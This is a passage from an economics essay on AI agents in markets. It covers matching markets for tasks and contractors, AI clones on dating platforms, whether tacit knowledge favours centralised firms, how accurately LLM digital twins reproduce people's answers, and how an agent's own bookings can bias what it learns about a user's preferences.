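The clearest allocation problem is in the mixed runs, where who got to trade depended partly on luck. Agents were assigned by chance, and people with Opus, the better agent, completed about two more deals each, a large difference when the average participant took part in fewer than six. But better bargaining can also help goods reach the right people. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, training raised the share of trials in which the seller's agent sold to the top buyer from 0.564 to 0.707. For most of the office deals, nobody knows whether someone else would have valued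 the item more, though the snowboard almost certainly went to the wrong person.

The dog's day out is a small success on the discovery test. It wasn't a standard product, but one agent offered it, another accepted, and the two employees went out with the dog. This counts against the Mises Wire claim that agents can trade only what their objectives already cover, although the dog's owner presumably came up with the idea of offering it. Participants couldn't find out what they wanted by hesitating over a price, but comparing four different sets of purchases may have taught some of them a little about their tastes.

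The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading with colleagues, and nobody was trying to exploit the agents. The more serious limitation is that the same people never traded for themselves, so we can't say whether 186 deals was many or few, or whether the gap between $65 and $38 is larger than the gap between a good and a bad human haggler. Without agents, colleagues might have met halfway on every price or given things away.

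Without agents, the participants might also have hardly traded at all, since few people would spend a week bargaining over items that mostly sell for about $12. In that case, the agents brought some knowledge to market that would otherwise not have reached it, even if they lost some of it. A future experiment could check this by dividing the participants' belongings at random and having them sell half themselves.

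## Matching people whose wants are hard to describe

Agents may help most in markets where wants are hard to describe, such as those for jobs, contractors and partners. In these matching markets each side has to choose the other, so price plays a smaller part in deciding who trades with whom than it does for tin. A seller of oranges doesn't care what the buyer will do with them, but the owner of a historic staircase cares a great deal who repairs it. Websites for such markets have mostly relied on forms, which have boxes only for what the designer thought to ask. A language model that can read a paragraph in the customer's own words should therefore be compared with a form, which may leave out most of what matters to the customer.

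### A paragraph instead of fifty rankings

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, tested this with 781 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant described the tasks they liked and disliked, as if advising a friend who would choose for them, and then ranked 50 tasks that differed in pay, length and type of work.

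The rankings were poor data. The tasks started in random order, and rearranging 50 items into an unrelated order takes about 39 moves on average. The participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the order they had been shown. Most people moved their favourites to the top and left the middle alone, so much of each ranking was still in the random starting order. MBA students who ranked 31 company projects did much the same, even though they would spend a semester on the project they were assigned.

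The descriptions contained information that no ranking would have revealed. One person avoided anything to do with animals because an earlier study had shown upsetting images without warning. If none of the 50 tasks involves animals, the ranking can't reflect this, but a model given the description can apply it to a task posted next month. This partly answers the Mises Wire objection about new products, because an agent can judge something new if its principal has described a general taste that covers it.

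To turn a description into numbers, Rusak and colleagues gave the person's top-ranked task a value of 1 and had a model pick the task that fitted the description worst, which got 0. The model then compared each remaining task with a gamble between the top-ranked task and the worst one, and estimated what chance of getting the top-ranked task would make the person indifferent between the two options. If that chance was 70 percent, the remaining task was worth 0.7.

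These values show how strongly people prefer one task to another, as well as the order in which they rank them. Suppose three people all rank a puzzle first, a survey second and a map exercise third. With only their rankings, the best anyone can do is draw lots. But suppose all three value the puzzle at 1 and the map exercise at 0, while one values the survey at 0.8 and the other two value it at 0.2. In a Hylland-Zeckhauser market, each person gets the same amount of artificial money, say one token, and spends it on chances of getting tasks. At prices of two tokens for the puzzle, one for the survey and nothing for the map exercise, the first person buys the survey outright, and the other two each buy a half chance of the puzzle. The first person's expected value rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the others' from 0.4 to 0.5, so prices based on people's written descriptions of their tastes leave all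 three better off.

Two days later, 704 participants came back and chose between tasks that three methods had assigned them in simulated markets of 50 people. The first method was a Hylland-Zeckhauser market run on the model's values. The second let people pick in random order according to their own rankings. In the third, each person applied for a single task and risked losing it to someone else. When few people wanted the same tasks, about 45 percent preferred the task from their own application, about 35 percent the task from the rankings, and about a fifth the task from the model's values. When many wanted the same tasks, the share who preferred the task from the model's values rose substantially.

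When competition was heavy, the matches from people's own rankings were the most popular, so Rusak and colleagues' abstract goes too far in concluding that participants prefer the model's matches in that condition. The comparison also changes the source of the preferences and the method of assigning tasks at once. The rankings had an advantage too, because over 90 percent of matches in preliminary simulations came from people's top 15 tasks, which they had sorted with care. The model should help more when people have to settle for tasks lower on their lists.

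### How much of the match comes from the person

The model's rankings were much closer to people's own than a random order would be, and closest for those who had put the most effort into ranking. But a random order is easy to beat. Most people like good pay for short tasks, so even a model with no information about a participant would probably do better than random. Giving the model someone else's description would show how much the right description adds.

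*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) suggests that a model can predict many of a person's choices from what people generally prefer. It reports that when GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this without any insight into individuals, so its accuracy can be mistaken for knowledge of the person. If 70 percent of people prefer one of two lives, two strangers agree 58 percent of the time, while a model that always picks the popular life agrees with 70 percent of people.

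Writing may also be the wrong way to convey what is particular to someone. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), people conveyed their preferences better by choosing than by writing prompts, mainly because they struggled to put their preferences into words. As few as two choices predicted as much as a prompt did. The gap was largest among the people whose wants a simple rule describes worst, those who more often chose between gambles in ways that conflict with standard expected utility theory (Allais-type patterns).

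This fits what Polanyi would have predicted, but it favours agents over forms, because an agent can observe two choices as easily as it can read a paragraph. The model in the Prolific experiment already did a little of this, taking each person's favourite task from the ranking rather than the description.

### A simulated market for contractors

*The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay by Alex Imas and the writer Rohit Krishnan on Strange Loop Canon, describes a version of the taste-description experiment with 10 to 100 jobs to rank. As the list grew, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable, whereas scoring one more job takes a model almost no extra work.

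Imas and Krishnan then simulated a whole market in which customers look for contractors. Each customer weights six attributes by how much she cares about them, and her weights add up to 1. The value of a match is the weighted sum of the contractor's scores on those attributes, minus what the customer spent on searching.

Suppose a customer puts a total weight of 0.25 on price, availability and distance, and 0.75 on three things that aren't on the form, such as skill with old timber. One contractor scores 0.9 on the attributes on the form and 0.3 on the rest, so he is worth 0.45 to her. Another scores 0.5 and 0.9 and is worth 0.80, but he ranks below the first contractor when only the attributes on the form are counted.

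The simulation compared forms with free text. It also compared search, in which customers message contractors one after another, with central matching, in which the platform picks the match. Free text read by a language model led to better matches in every case and also changed which kind of market worked best. Central matching could beat search once the platform had a good estimate of the weights, especially if each message took much of the customer's time or attention. When the platform could not learn what customers wanted, search did better because customers could refine their choice as they went.

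Imas and Krishnan expected follow-up questions to matter most, but most of the gain came from the model extracting more from the same messy text than a rule-based program could. They acknowledge that their prompts may be to blame. But in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, which studied real people, Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that a model's open-ended questions often drew out more than the prompts people wrote unaided. The results probably differ because a simulated customer writes from a complete list of six weights, while a real one may not think of dust until someone asks whether she will be living in the house during the work.

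The designers wrote customers' true preferences into the simulation, so it cannot represent wants that people form while choosing. They added random noise to the preference weights, which made little difference, but the weights still varied around fixed values that the platform could find.

When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare dropped by 88 percent. If these figures share a baseline, contractors sent only about a fifth as many replies in total, rather than the same number spread over more requests. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a broader survey with no such simulation, also lists congestion as a drawback of agents that offsets the benefits of easier search and communication.

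Imas and Krishnan recovered most of the lost welfare by introducing money and an exchange. With 1,000 customers and 1,000 contractors there are a million possible conversations, but far fewer are necessary if each side can look at prices first. A description can show that a contractor suits a staircase, but it can't show that forty other people want him this month and that some of them need him more. The price reflects that demand. Prices were therefore still needed alongside better inference about individuals, and at full adoption that inference made them more necessary.

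### Two meetings against unlimited copies

Liang's theoretical model in *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) is much less favourable to inference. In the model, a dating platform builds an AI copy of each user, compares the copies and introduces the two people whose copies are most alike. Liang proves that if personality has enough dimensions, a person does better by meeting two people and choosing between them than by using the platform, even if it can search unlimited copies.

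Each person is a point in a space with one dimension per attribute, and the closer two people are, the better they suit each other. The searcher sits at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and the candidates are scattered evenly through it. Each person's copy is their true position plus a random error on every attribute. The platform picks the candidate whose copy is closest to the searcher's copy. Meeting in person reveals the true distance between them.

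Even when two copies match perfectly, some distance remains between the people, because errors in the copies may have hidden a real difference. Adding more candidates can't remove this distance, so enough meetings will always produce a closer match than the platform. With one attribute and errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, it takes 17 meetings.

The share of people within a distance r of the centre is r raised to the power of the number of attributes, so it shrinks as attributes are added. Half of all people are within 0.5 when there is one attribute, but only about 1.6 percent are when there are six. With 150 attributes, about one person in 7 million is within 0.9. Nearly everyone is then close to the edge and about equally unsuitable, while the errors in the copies add up across attributes. With enough attributes, chance errors determine which copy is closest.

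Liang's formulas give these expected distances for errors of 0.05:

| Attributes | One random stranger | Better of two people met in person | Best match from unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 150 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.864 |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 0.9985 | 0.9988 |

With six attributes, as in the contractor simulation, it would take around 30,000 meetings to do better than unlimited copies. So the two models are compatible, and the main difference between them is how complicated people are in each.

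Real platforms have limited pools, which brings the crossover forward. In Liang's own simulation with 10,000 candidates, two meetings overtook the platform at about 150 attributes. (She gives the variance of the errors as 0.05, but by her formula that much noise would put the crossover at around 24 attributes even with unlimited candidates. A standard deviation of 0.05 fits the result much better.)

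The advantage of meeting in person is also very small. With 1,000 attributes, two meetings reduce the expected distance from 0.9990 to 0.9985. Neither method produces a good match, and the theorem establishes only which one comes closer.

This result depends heavily on how the copies' errors grow with the number of attributes. The ball keeps a radius of 1 however many attributes there are, so people differ less on each one as more are added, but the copies' error on each attribute stays the same. In the concert example's terms, the best weight on the person falls from 0.98 with six attributes to 0.72 with 150 and 0.29 with 1,000. Liang's platform therefore has less information about each attribute the more attributes there are. If the copies instead stayed as accurate, relative to the differences between people, as they are with six attributes, the best match from unlimited copies would settle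 at a distance of about 0.2, while the best match from two meetings would stay near 1. (The pool would have to be astronomically large, since so few people are that close.) Liang shows that for any fixed number of attributes, the distance shrinks to zero as the copies become more accurate.

Liang's model also favours meeting in person by assuming that a first date reveals all 150 attributes without error, that all attributes count equally, and that none can be predicted from the others. If a handful of traits mattered most, or if punctual people also tended to be tidy, the effective number of dimensions would be much smaller. Liang grants this but cites studies of couples which suggest that compatibility does not reduce to a few traits. She also leaves out whether the other person would agree to the match, but expects including this to strengthen her result, because popular candidates on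 a large platform have more admirers to choose from.

One compromise is to let the platform draw up a shortlist and then meet the people on it. Liang conjectures that with enough attributes the shortlist would be hardly better than a random selection, although with six attributes it would be excellent. The case for agents in these markets depends more on how accurate copies of real people are than on the size of the pool, and experiments can measure that accuracy.

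Liang also divides candidates into a data-rich group, whose copies are more accurate, and a data-poor group who are otherwise the same. A data-rich searcher is more likely to end up with someone data-rich. By her formula, if the data-poor group's errors are 0.1 instead of 0.05, this bias is negligible with six attributes and overwhelming with 150. The searcher benefits, because a close match between accurate copies is better evidence that two people suit each other. But a good candidate who has posted little about herself may never come up. Such a market would fail the allocation test, and complaints are unlikely to correct it, because neither she nor the person she would have suited learns of the missed match.

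Liang applies the model to hiring, therapy and house-hunting as well as dating. A family may be unable to describe the house they want but recognise it when they walk in, as the cook at the harbour recognised a bad crate of fish.

### If tacit knowledge can be copied, who should decide?

Hayek argued for leaving decisions to the person on the spot because nobody else could have that person's knowledge. If the optimists are right and AI can capture much of what people could never write down, that reason weakens. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that central control becomes more efficient because AI turns local knowledge into data that a firm can copy, and because it can process far more data than a human manager.

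Their main example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. A manager who learns what the neighbourhood likes makes her café more profitable, but no contract can specify that learning in advance. How hard she tries depends on her share of the gains, which depends on what she could earn if she and headquarters fell out, and owning the ovens would let her carry on alone.

When her knowledge can't be transferred, she should own them. Headquarters gains nothing from owning ovens that are useless without her, and she would have less reason to learn. When knowledge is no obstacle, central ownership may be better because it allows headquarters to coordinate the two cafés. A sufficient condition is

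λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α is the share of the value of that effort, without such coordination, that she could realise on her own. If α is 0.2, central ownership is better as long as joint direction makes her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI moves cafés from the case where her knowledge is stuck with her to the case where only this condition matters. They suggest, for instance, that Walmart's systems can now learn about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream from sales data, which once gave the local shopkeeper an advantage. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this.

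Some knowledge would therefore stop passing through markets. A chain that moves stock between its own cafés doesn't have to buy or sell anything, so outsiders see no price change. If the chain is large enough, prices could lose more knowledge this way than through agents' mistakes in bidding.

The argument is strongest for knowledge that already exists. Sales records can show headquarters what last year's customers liked, but Hayek was concerned with change, and somebody still has to notice that a new office has opened across the street. In the café model, a manager without ovens has less reason to find out about such changes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that centralisation can weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. A firm could copy its managers' knowledge once and then find that they had stopped producing more.

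In a published reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb objects that tacit knowledge is often found at headquarters. A café chain's skill in marketing and managing supplies is hard to write down, while the franchise manual largely sets out the local manager's job. AI could therefore give an independent café owner the demand forecasts and stock control that only a chain could afford before. Goldfarb adds that AI may spread quickly to individuals, as computers and phones did, and that platforms such as Shopify already coordinate many small sellers without making their decisions for them. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms.

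Goldfarb's objection is good, but it does not show which effect is larger. Both sides agree that AI makes tacit knowledge easier to move, but they disagree about which way it will move. That probably depends on who keeps the records. A job seeker can take a written description of her tastes from one platform to another, but the weights a platform has inferred from it stay with that platform. Central matching, the kind that did well in the contractor simulation, requires one organisation to hold these weights for everyone. Similarly, for managers, whether a café's sales history belongs to the chain or to the person who runs the café may matter more than how well a model can analyse it.

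### What later customers learn

A search that ends without a purchase also produces knowledge. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models customers who arrive one after another, check whether a firm meets their needs, and perhaps buy. Each customer sees what the market recorded about earlier checks and purchases. In the paper's running example, a customer wants to hire a caterer, and an agent might ask whether the caterer is free on the date and whether the menu suits a guest with an allergy.

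Lucier and colleagues prove that making the same checks cheaper improves the market's information in the long run and leaves customers better off. The effects of making the checks more thorough are less certain. If an agent can run all its checks for a single cost and the market receives each result, customers also gain in the long run. If the market receives only an overall pass or fail for the caterer, more thorough checks can leave later customers worse off.

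Suppose a suitable lunch is worth $200 to each customer and costs $50, and a check costs $30. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of a pass is above 20 percent. Everyone knows that the caterer is free on half of all dates. Its menu suits either 90 percent or 30 percent of customers, and at first both seem equally likely, so the chance of a pass, which requires the caterer to be free and the menu to suit the customer, is 30 percent.

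Now four customers in a row find that the caterer is already booked. If the market sees the reason, the estimate stays at 30 percent, because a full diary is no evidence against the menu. If it sees only four failures, the menu comes under suspicion and the estimate falls to 19.5 percent. Nobody checks this caterer again, so no new evidence can correct the mistake, even if the menu suits 90 percent of customers. (Seeing the reasons doesn't rule out such mistakes, since a few unlucky allergies at the start could have the same effect.)

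In simulations over a limited period, cheaper search and more thorough search both helped customers, but more thorough search did not always reduce the number of useful firms dropped from the market too early. In longer runs, this problem went away with transcripts of the agents' conversations but persisted without them. When firms can set their own prices, more thorough search can also hurt customers by weakening competition.

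This version of the discovery test applies to the market, not the individual. When a canner buys less tin, the price moves and strangers benefit whether or not he wants them to. But if an agent rejects a caterer after a private conversation, strangers learn only what the platform chooses to publish. Publishing full transcripts would be risky, because the headphones experiment showed that such conversations can also reveal how much a customer would pay. A platform can still publish the reasons for rejections without identifying customers. It could report, for example, that of the last 20 checks, 11 failed on the date and two on the menu.

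## Digital twins: how much of the person is in the model

Liang's copies of dating-site users were points in a mathematical space, and each copy's usefulness depended on its distance from the original. Several research groups have tried to measure that distance for real people. They give a language model a long record of one person's answers, tell it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Researchers call the model together with the record a digital twin.

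### Nineteen studies of one panel

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) describes a public set of such records. In early 2025, 2,058 Americans each answered 500 questions about their personality, politics, reasoning and attitudes to money, taking 2.42 hours on average. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compares members of this panel with their twins in 19 new studies. The comparisons were registered in advance and covered 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Each twin was GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, given about 128,000 characters of its person's earlier answers.

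A twin's score is one minus the distance between its answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale of 1 to 5, a twin that is one point off scores 0.75. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, income and religion, and 0.734 with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. The model therefore achieved about 88 percent of the improvement over random answers without knowing anything about the person, and the demographic facts account for most of the rest. Using the long questionnaire instead of the demographic facts raised the score by only 0.002.

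Peng and colleagues also measured, for each outcome, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers. The average correlation was about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

### Why a high score needs so little knowledge

Suppose an employer asks its staff to rate the importance of a short commute from 1 to 5. A quarter of them answer 3, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 5. A model that answers 4 for everyone scores 0.875, although it gives no information about how they differ. A second model gives each person's true answer minus one. It scores only 0.75, but it ranks everyone correctly, and its correlation with the true answers is 1. If the employer had a few flats to let next to the office, the second model would be far more useful for deciding who should get them.

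The long records did help tell people apart. On one outcome, which measured how much people felt they lacked control, the correlation was 0.105 for twins with only demographic facts and 0.555 for twins with the full record. Accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A correlation of 0.20 is still very low for an agent that bids. With the bell curves from the concert example, it corresponds to a weight of about 0.04 on the person. A seat would sell for about $103.40 instead of $116.80, and only 28 percent of the seats would go to people who would have won one with their own bids, compared with 20 percent in a lottery. The comparison is a little harsh, because people don't answer the same question identically twice, and most of the 164 outcomes had nothing to do with willingness to pay.

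The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some of that is sensible caution, because an agent that is unsure of a person's answer should guess closer to the average. The concert agents did the same and still produced the wrong price. With a correlation of 0.20, the best estimates would vary only a fifth as much as the real answers.

Errors in the average are worse for prices because they are shared. The average twin answer was 0.352 standard deviations from the average human answer, and the difference was statistically significant in 125 outcomes. Peng and colleagues point out that a poll of about ten people would come roughly as close. In the concert example, where values have a standard deviation of $20, an error of 0.352 standard deviations in everyone's bid would move the price by $7.

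A better model might not fix this. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1 in the same tests, though stronger models have since replaced both. More telling evidence comes from a conventional machine-learning program, whose correlation stayed below 0.29 even though it had the full records and also learned from up to 650 people's actual answers to the new question. Much of what makes one person answer differently from another apparently wasn't in the 500 answers.

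### Five distortions, and what they do to demand

In a revised version of the paper, Peng and colleagues call twins "funhouse mirrors" and list five ways they distort people. The first, insufficient individuation, is the lack of variety just described.

The second is stereotyping. In a study that asked about fees and surcharges, liberals favoured regulating them more than conservatives did, but the twins exaggerated the difference. When nothing in the record covers a question, the model can fill the gap with the same answer for everyone. Any participant could have said in a few words how much schooling their father had, a private fact, but almost 100 percent of the twins answered that he had only finished high school.

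Third, twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues call this representation bias. In a market where twins bid for people, an affluent moderate's twin would represent her preferences more accurately than her poorer neighbour's twin would represent his, even if both people had answered the same questions.

The fourth distortion is ideological. The twins' answers showed more trust in other people and a more favorable view of technology than their originals' answers did. The twins rated online tracking as less intrusive and hiring algorithms less negatively. An agent with this bias might trade personal data for a discount when its principal would have refused.

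The fifth is hyper-rationality. Twins knew far more than people about fees and surcharges and were less prone to familiar errors of judgment. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also finds that twins decide more like *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economics textbooks, than like human beings. This makes them poor replicas but might make them good agents, since few people would want an agent that overlooks a surcharge as they do. Peng and colleagues suggest that twins may be more promising as well-informed advisers than as copies.

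Nobody has drawn a clear line between people's mistakes and their wants. In the tests by Toubia and colleagues, about 45 percent of people would refuse a vaccine that carried a 5 percent risk of death but protected them from a flu with a 10 percent risk. Only 4 percent of their digital twins refused. Many people would rather run a risk from nature than cause one by their own act. This can be called a bias, but an agent that corrected it would be overruling them.

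Toubia and colleagues provide some direct evidence about purchases. They asked participants whether they would buy each of 40 products, such as a large bottle of Purex laundry detergent for $5.98, at prices drawn at random. They used the answers to draw a demand curve, which shows the share of people who would buy at each price. When the same people answered again two weeks later, the average curve was practically identical. The twins' curve sloped downwards at positive prices, as it should, but the pattern did not hold when products were free. This flaw may matter because free trials and giveaways are common.

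Demand also has to change when circumstances do. In one of the later studies, a digital certificate raised people's opinion of a luxury product's value but didn't change the twins' answers. In another, people's answers changed more than the twins' did when researchers altered the details of a scenario. In other cases the twins overreacted, for example after writing about feeling grateful. A market of twins would probably fail the responsiveness test, reacting too little to some kinds of news and too much to others.

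### Interviews, reviews and dairy-free cheese

Other studies report much better results. In 2024, Park and colleagues built twins of over 1,000 people from interview transcripts. Toubia and colleagues report that these twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports 86 percent for twins based on both interviews and surveys.

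These percentages are relative accuracies, a twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. Some adjustment of this kind is fair, because a twin can't be expected to match an answer the person wouldn't repeat. But this one makes weak predictors look better than they are. In the tests by Toubia and colleagues, people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.7 percent and the twins reached 71.7 percent, a relative accuracy of 88 percent. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent, a relative accuracy of 72 percent. The twins closed 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency.

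Park and colleagues also reported a correlation above 0.20, but they calculated it across one person's answers to different questions, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across different people's answers to one question. Nearly everyone rates certain things higher than others, so a model with no personal data can do well on the first kind of correlation. Interviews may still be better raw material than questionnaires, since people can bring up things that no form asks about. Testing this would require scoring both kinds of twin in the same way.

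In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) built digital twins of active Reddit users from their existing reviews and comments, including those on unrelated subjects, which might reveal someone's job or habits. When a twin had to choose between two products, the software looked up that user's most relevant remarks and passed them to the model. The twins predicted real users' preferences with 87.73 percent accuracy.

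This appears to be the best result. Reviews might work because people write them after living with a product, so a review can contain wants that the writer discovered only by using it. But as with the task descriptions on Prolific, only a test with somebody else's reviews would show how much of the 87.73 percent is specific to the person. People who review products on Reddit may also be unusually good at putting their tastes into words.

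A model can predict a group well but be of little use for predicting any one member. *TASTEBENCH* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) compiles more than 21,000 human evaluations of 215 plant-based foods, such as meat substitutes and dairy-free cheese. Models had to predict which of two products of the same kind the tasting panel, on average, found more like the animal original. The best model, using information such as ingredients, nutrition and photographs, was right for 66.1 percent of the pairs. The median panellist, who had eaten the food, agreed with the panel's average on 65.0 percent.

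So software that has never tasted anything can predict the group about as well as a typical taster can. Random variation in the panels' ratings puts the ceiling at about 82.5 percent, so there is room to improve. But the tasters hardly agreed with one another. Even a model that predicted the panel's average perfectly would rank only about 65 percent of pairs as the median taster did. A food company deciding which recipe to test next would be happy with the average. An agent buying dinner for one person would need to know where that person departs from it. (The panels in this test rated similarity, too, and someone may prefer a cheese that is less like the original.)

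A twin can also be convincing for reasons unrelated to what the person wants. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which a player chats with two hidden partners and has to work out which one is a particular friend. The researchers built a software imitator of one of their own team from ten years of that person's messages. Players picked the software over a human impersonator in 7 of 10 rounds, and picked the real researcher over the software in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from chance, so they don't yet show how good the imitation is.

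The players were judging vocabulary, personality and knowledge of the author's life, none of which indicates how much the author would pay for a sofa. Wellyanto and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model on someone's messages captured their chat style better, while looking up old messages worked better for their opinions and preferences. A principal whose agent sounds like her may trust it with decisions it has no special ability to make.

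### From a stated trade-off to a prior

If most of a twin is model prior, it matters how good the prior is and how quickly evidence about the person can replace it. In October 2026, Arcanjo, Li and Stein measured both in *Agentic-Priors* to help agents that have not yet seen their user make any choices.

A language model reads a description of the choice and, if available, a short profile of the user. For a Swiss traveller choosing between trains, the profile might say that she commutes second class and pays her own fare. The model then outputs her trade-offs in money, for example that she would pay 60 francs to save an hour.

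Next, the software converts these amounts into coefficients, which are the weights of price, time and other attributes in a formula for choice. The formula adds up an option's weighted attributes to get its utility, V. With two options, the probability of choosing the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(V₁ − V₂))

Suppose a fast train costs 40 francs more than a slow one and saves an hour, and 20 francs are worth one unit of utility. A traveller who values time at 60 francs an hour gains three units from the hour saved and loses two to the higher fare. The net gain is one unit, which gives a 73 percent probability that the traveller takes the fast train.

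The software treats the coefficients as uncertain and places a bell curve around each one. These curves are the prior. Whenever the user makes a choice, the software uses Bayes' rule to shift the curves towards the values that make that choice more likely.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of human choices, mostly from surveys, holding back 100 users in each. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly from each kind of information. The last column adds the user's own earlier choices to the prior with the user's profile, with the number of earlier choices in brackets.

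| What people chose between | Blank prior | Model told only the task | Model told the task and the person | Survey of other people | After the person's own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss trains and cars | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 70.3 | 72.4 (6) |
| Ways to travel in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 78.3 | 81.1 (3) |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.1 | 67.8 (12) |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.1 | 54.2 (12) |
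| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 66.0 | 73.3 (3) |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 73.6 (5) |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.5 | 70.9 (11) |

On four of the seven, the profile made the first guess slightly worse, though only the drop for credit cards was statistically significant. The profile helped with Swiss travel, London travel and beer. The London profiles included driving licences, cars in the household and free travel passes, private facts that directly limit what a person can do. The credit-card profiles contained only age, gender and income. But car buyers also supplied many facts, such as whether they could charge a car at home, and these did not improve the model's guess.

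To measure how much the language model's prior helped, Arcanjo and colleagues compared it with a conventional statistical model fitted to surveys of increasing size. They scored both models on the probabilities each gave to the choices, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. The statistical model overtook the language model once the survey included between 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset. This is close to the ten-person poll in the twin studies, although the two measures differ. On most datasets, the prior helped about as much without the user's profile as with it. It is a useful head start for a new product that nobody has surveyed, but a market researcher could get as much from a small survey done in an afternoon.

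Six of seven other language models made similar first guesses. The seventh, Gemma-3-12B, gave implausibly large sums of money, and its probabilities were worse than a blank prior's on two of the three datasets where it was tested. If many people's agents relied on a model like that, they would all overbid.

### How fast choices displace the prior

A few real choices improved predictions more than any profile did. For London travel, electric cars and beer, a single observed choice eliminated the language model's lead in accuracy over a blank prior. After three observed trips by a London traveller, the predictions were right 81 percent of the time, up from 62 percent at the start. Ellis and Huang similarly found that two choices predicted as much as a written prompt.

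How fast an agent learns depends on how uncertain its starting estimates are. Arcanjo and colleagues first asked the language model for a plausible range around each amount, but the ranges were far too narrow. They had to widen the ranges about 16-fold for the agent to learn from choices as quickly as it did with a standard width they had set themselves.

They also tried asking eight times and using the spread of the replies as the uncertainty. For Swiss travel, this gave a better first guess than the standard method, with 70.1 percent correct instead of 62.5. After six choices the two methods were equally accurate, but the standard method's probabilities had improved a great deal, while those from the eight replies had barely improved. Comparing the methods only before the first choice would therefore have favored the one that improved less. The eight replies might be enough for an agent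 that only picks a train, but an agent that bids also needs an estimate of how much its principal prefers that train.

### Generated answers as priors

Sanjog Misra, one of the economists behind the used-car experiment, argues in *Foundation Priors* (Misra, 2025) that everything a language model generates about people should be treated as part of the prior, not as data. A model can easily produce any number of answers. If they counted as observations, a researcher could generate a million and become certain of the result without asking anyone.

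Misra also describes how the user's own beliefs influence the output. Someone who asks a model for ice-cream sales in Chicago, for example, expects them to be higher in summer. If the output doesn't show this, she rewrites the prompt until the figures look right. The final figures reflect both the model's training and her expectations, so she can't use them to check those expectations. Misra calls this epistemic circularity. He proposes treating the output as a foundation prior and explicitly choosing how much to trust it by setting a parameter, λ. When λ is zero, the generated answers don't affect the conclusion, and larger values move the conclusion closer to them.

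People who set up their own twins could easily fall into the same circular reasoning. Suppose a man thinks of himself as careful with money and edits his twin's instructions until it sounds like him. The twin will then be careful with money. If he actually spends freely whenever he is tired, his receipts show this but his self-description doesn't, so his edits will have removed any hint of it from the twin.

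### When the agent makes the choices

The learning in *Agentic-Priors* depends on software observing people's choices. An agent that works well makes most of those choices for them, and in a record its purchases look much the same as purchases people make themselves.

If the traveller in the two-train example really values an hour at 20 francs, she takes the slow train 73 percent of the time. Her agent considers only two values, 20 francs and 60 francs, and starts with a prior of 80 percent on 60. Each slow trip multiplies the agent's odds in favour of 20 francs by e, or about 2.7, and each fast trip divides them by the same factor. In ten trips she would typically take the slow train seven times and the fast one three times, after which the agent would put 93 percent on 20 francs.

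If the agent books the ten trips instead, it chooses the fast train every time, because it puts an 80 percent probability on her valuing an hour at 60 francs. These bookings are no evidence of her preferences, since the agent would have made them whichever figure was true. If it correctly ignores them, the probability stays at 80 percent however many trips it books. If it counts them as her choices, the odds in favour of 60 francs rise from 4:1 to about 88,000:1 after ten trips. She would then have to book for herself about 25 times, on average, before the agent assigned equal probability to 20 and 60 francs.

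This is a private version of the feedback loop in the concert example, and a few real choices in the record may not stop it. In this example, an agent that logs every booking as hers moves further from the truth unless she makes more than about two thirds of the bookings herself.

Complaints could correct the agent, but people rarely notice that they spent an unnecessary 40 francs on a pleasant, fast journey. The obvious fix is to label each booking with who made it and learn only from hers. The agent also has to leave some decisions to her, which gives her a reason to consider what an hour is worth. If it let her book one trip in five, it would typically reach even odds after about 15 trips and 93 percent after about 50.

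## Shopping and freight agents that share the same defaults

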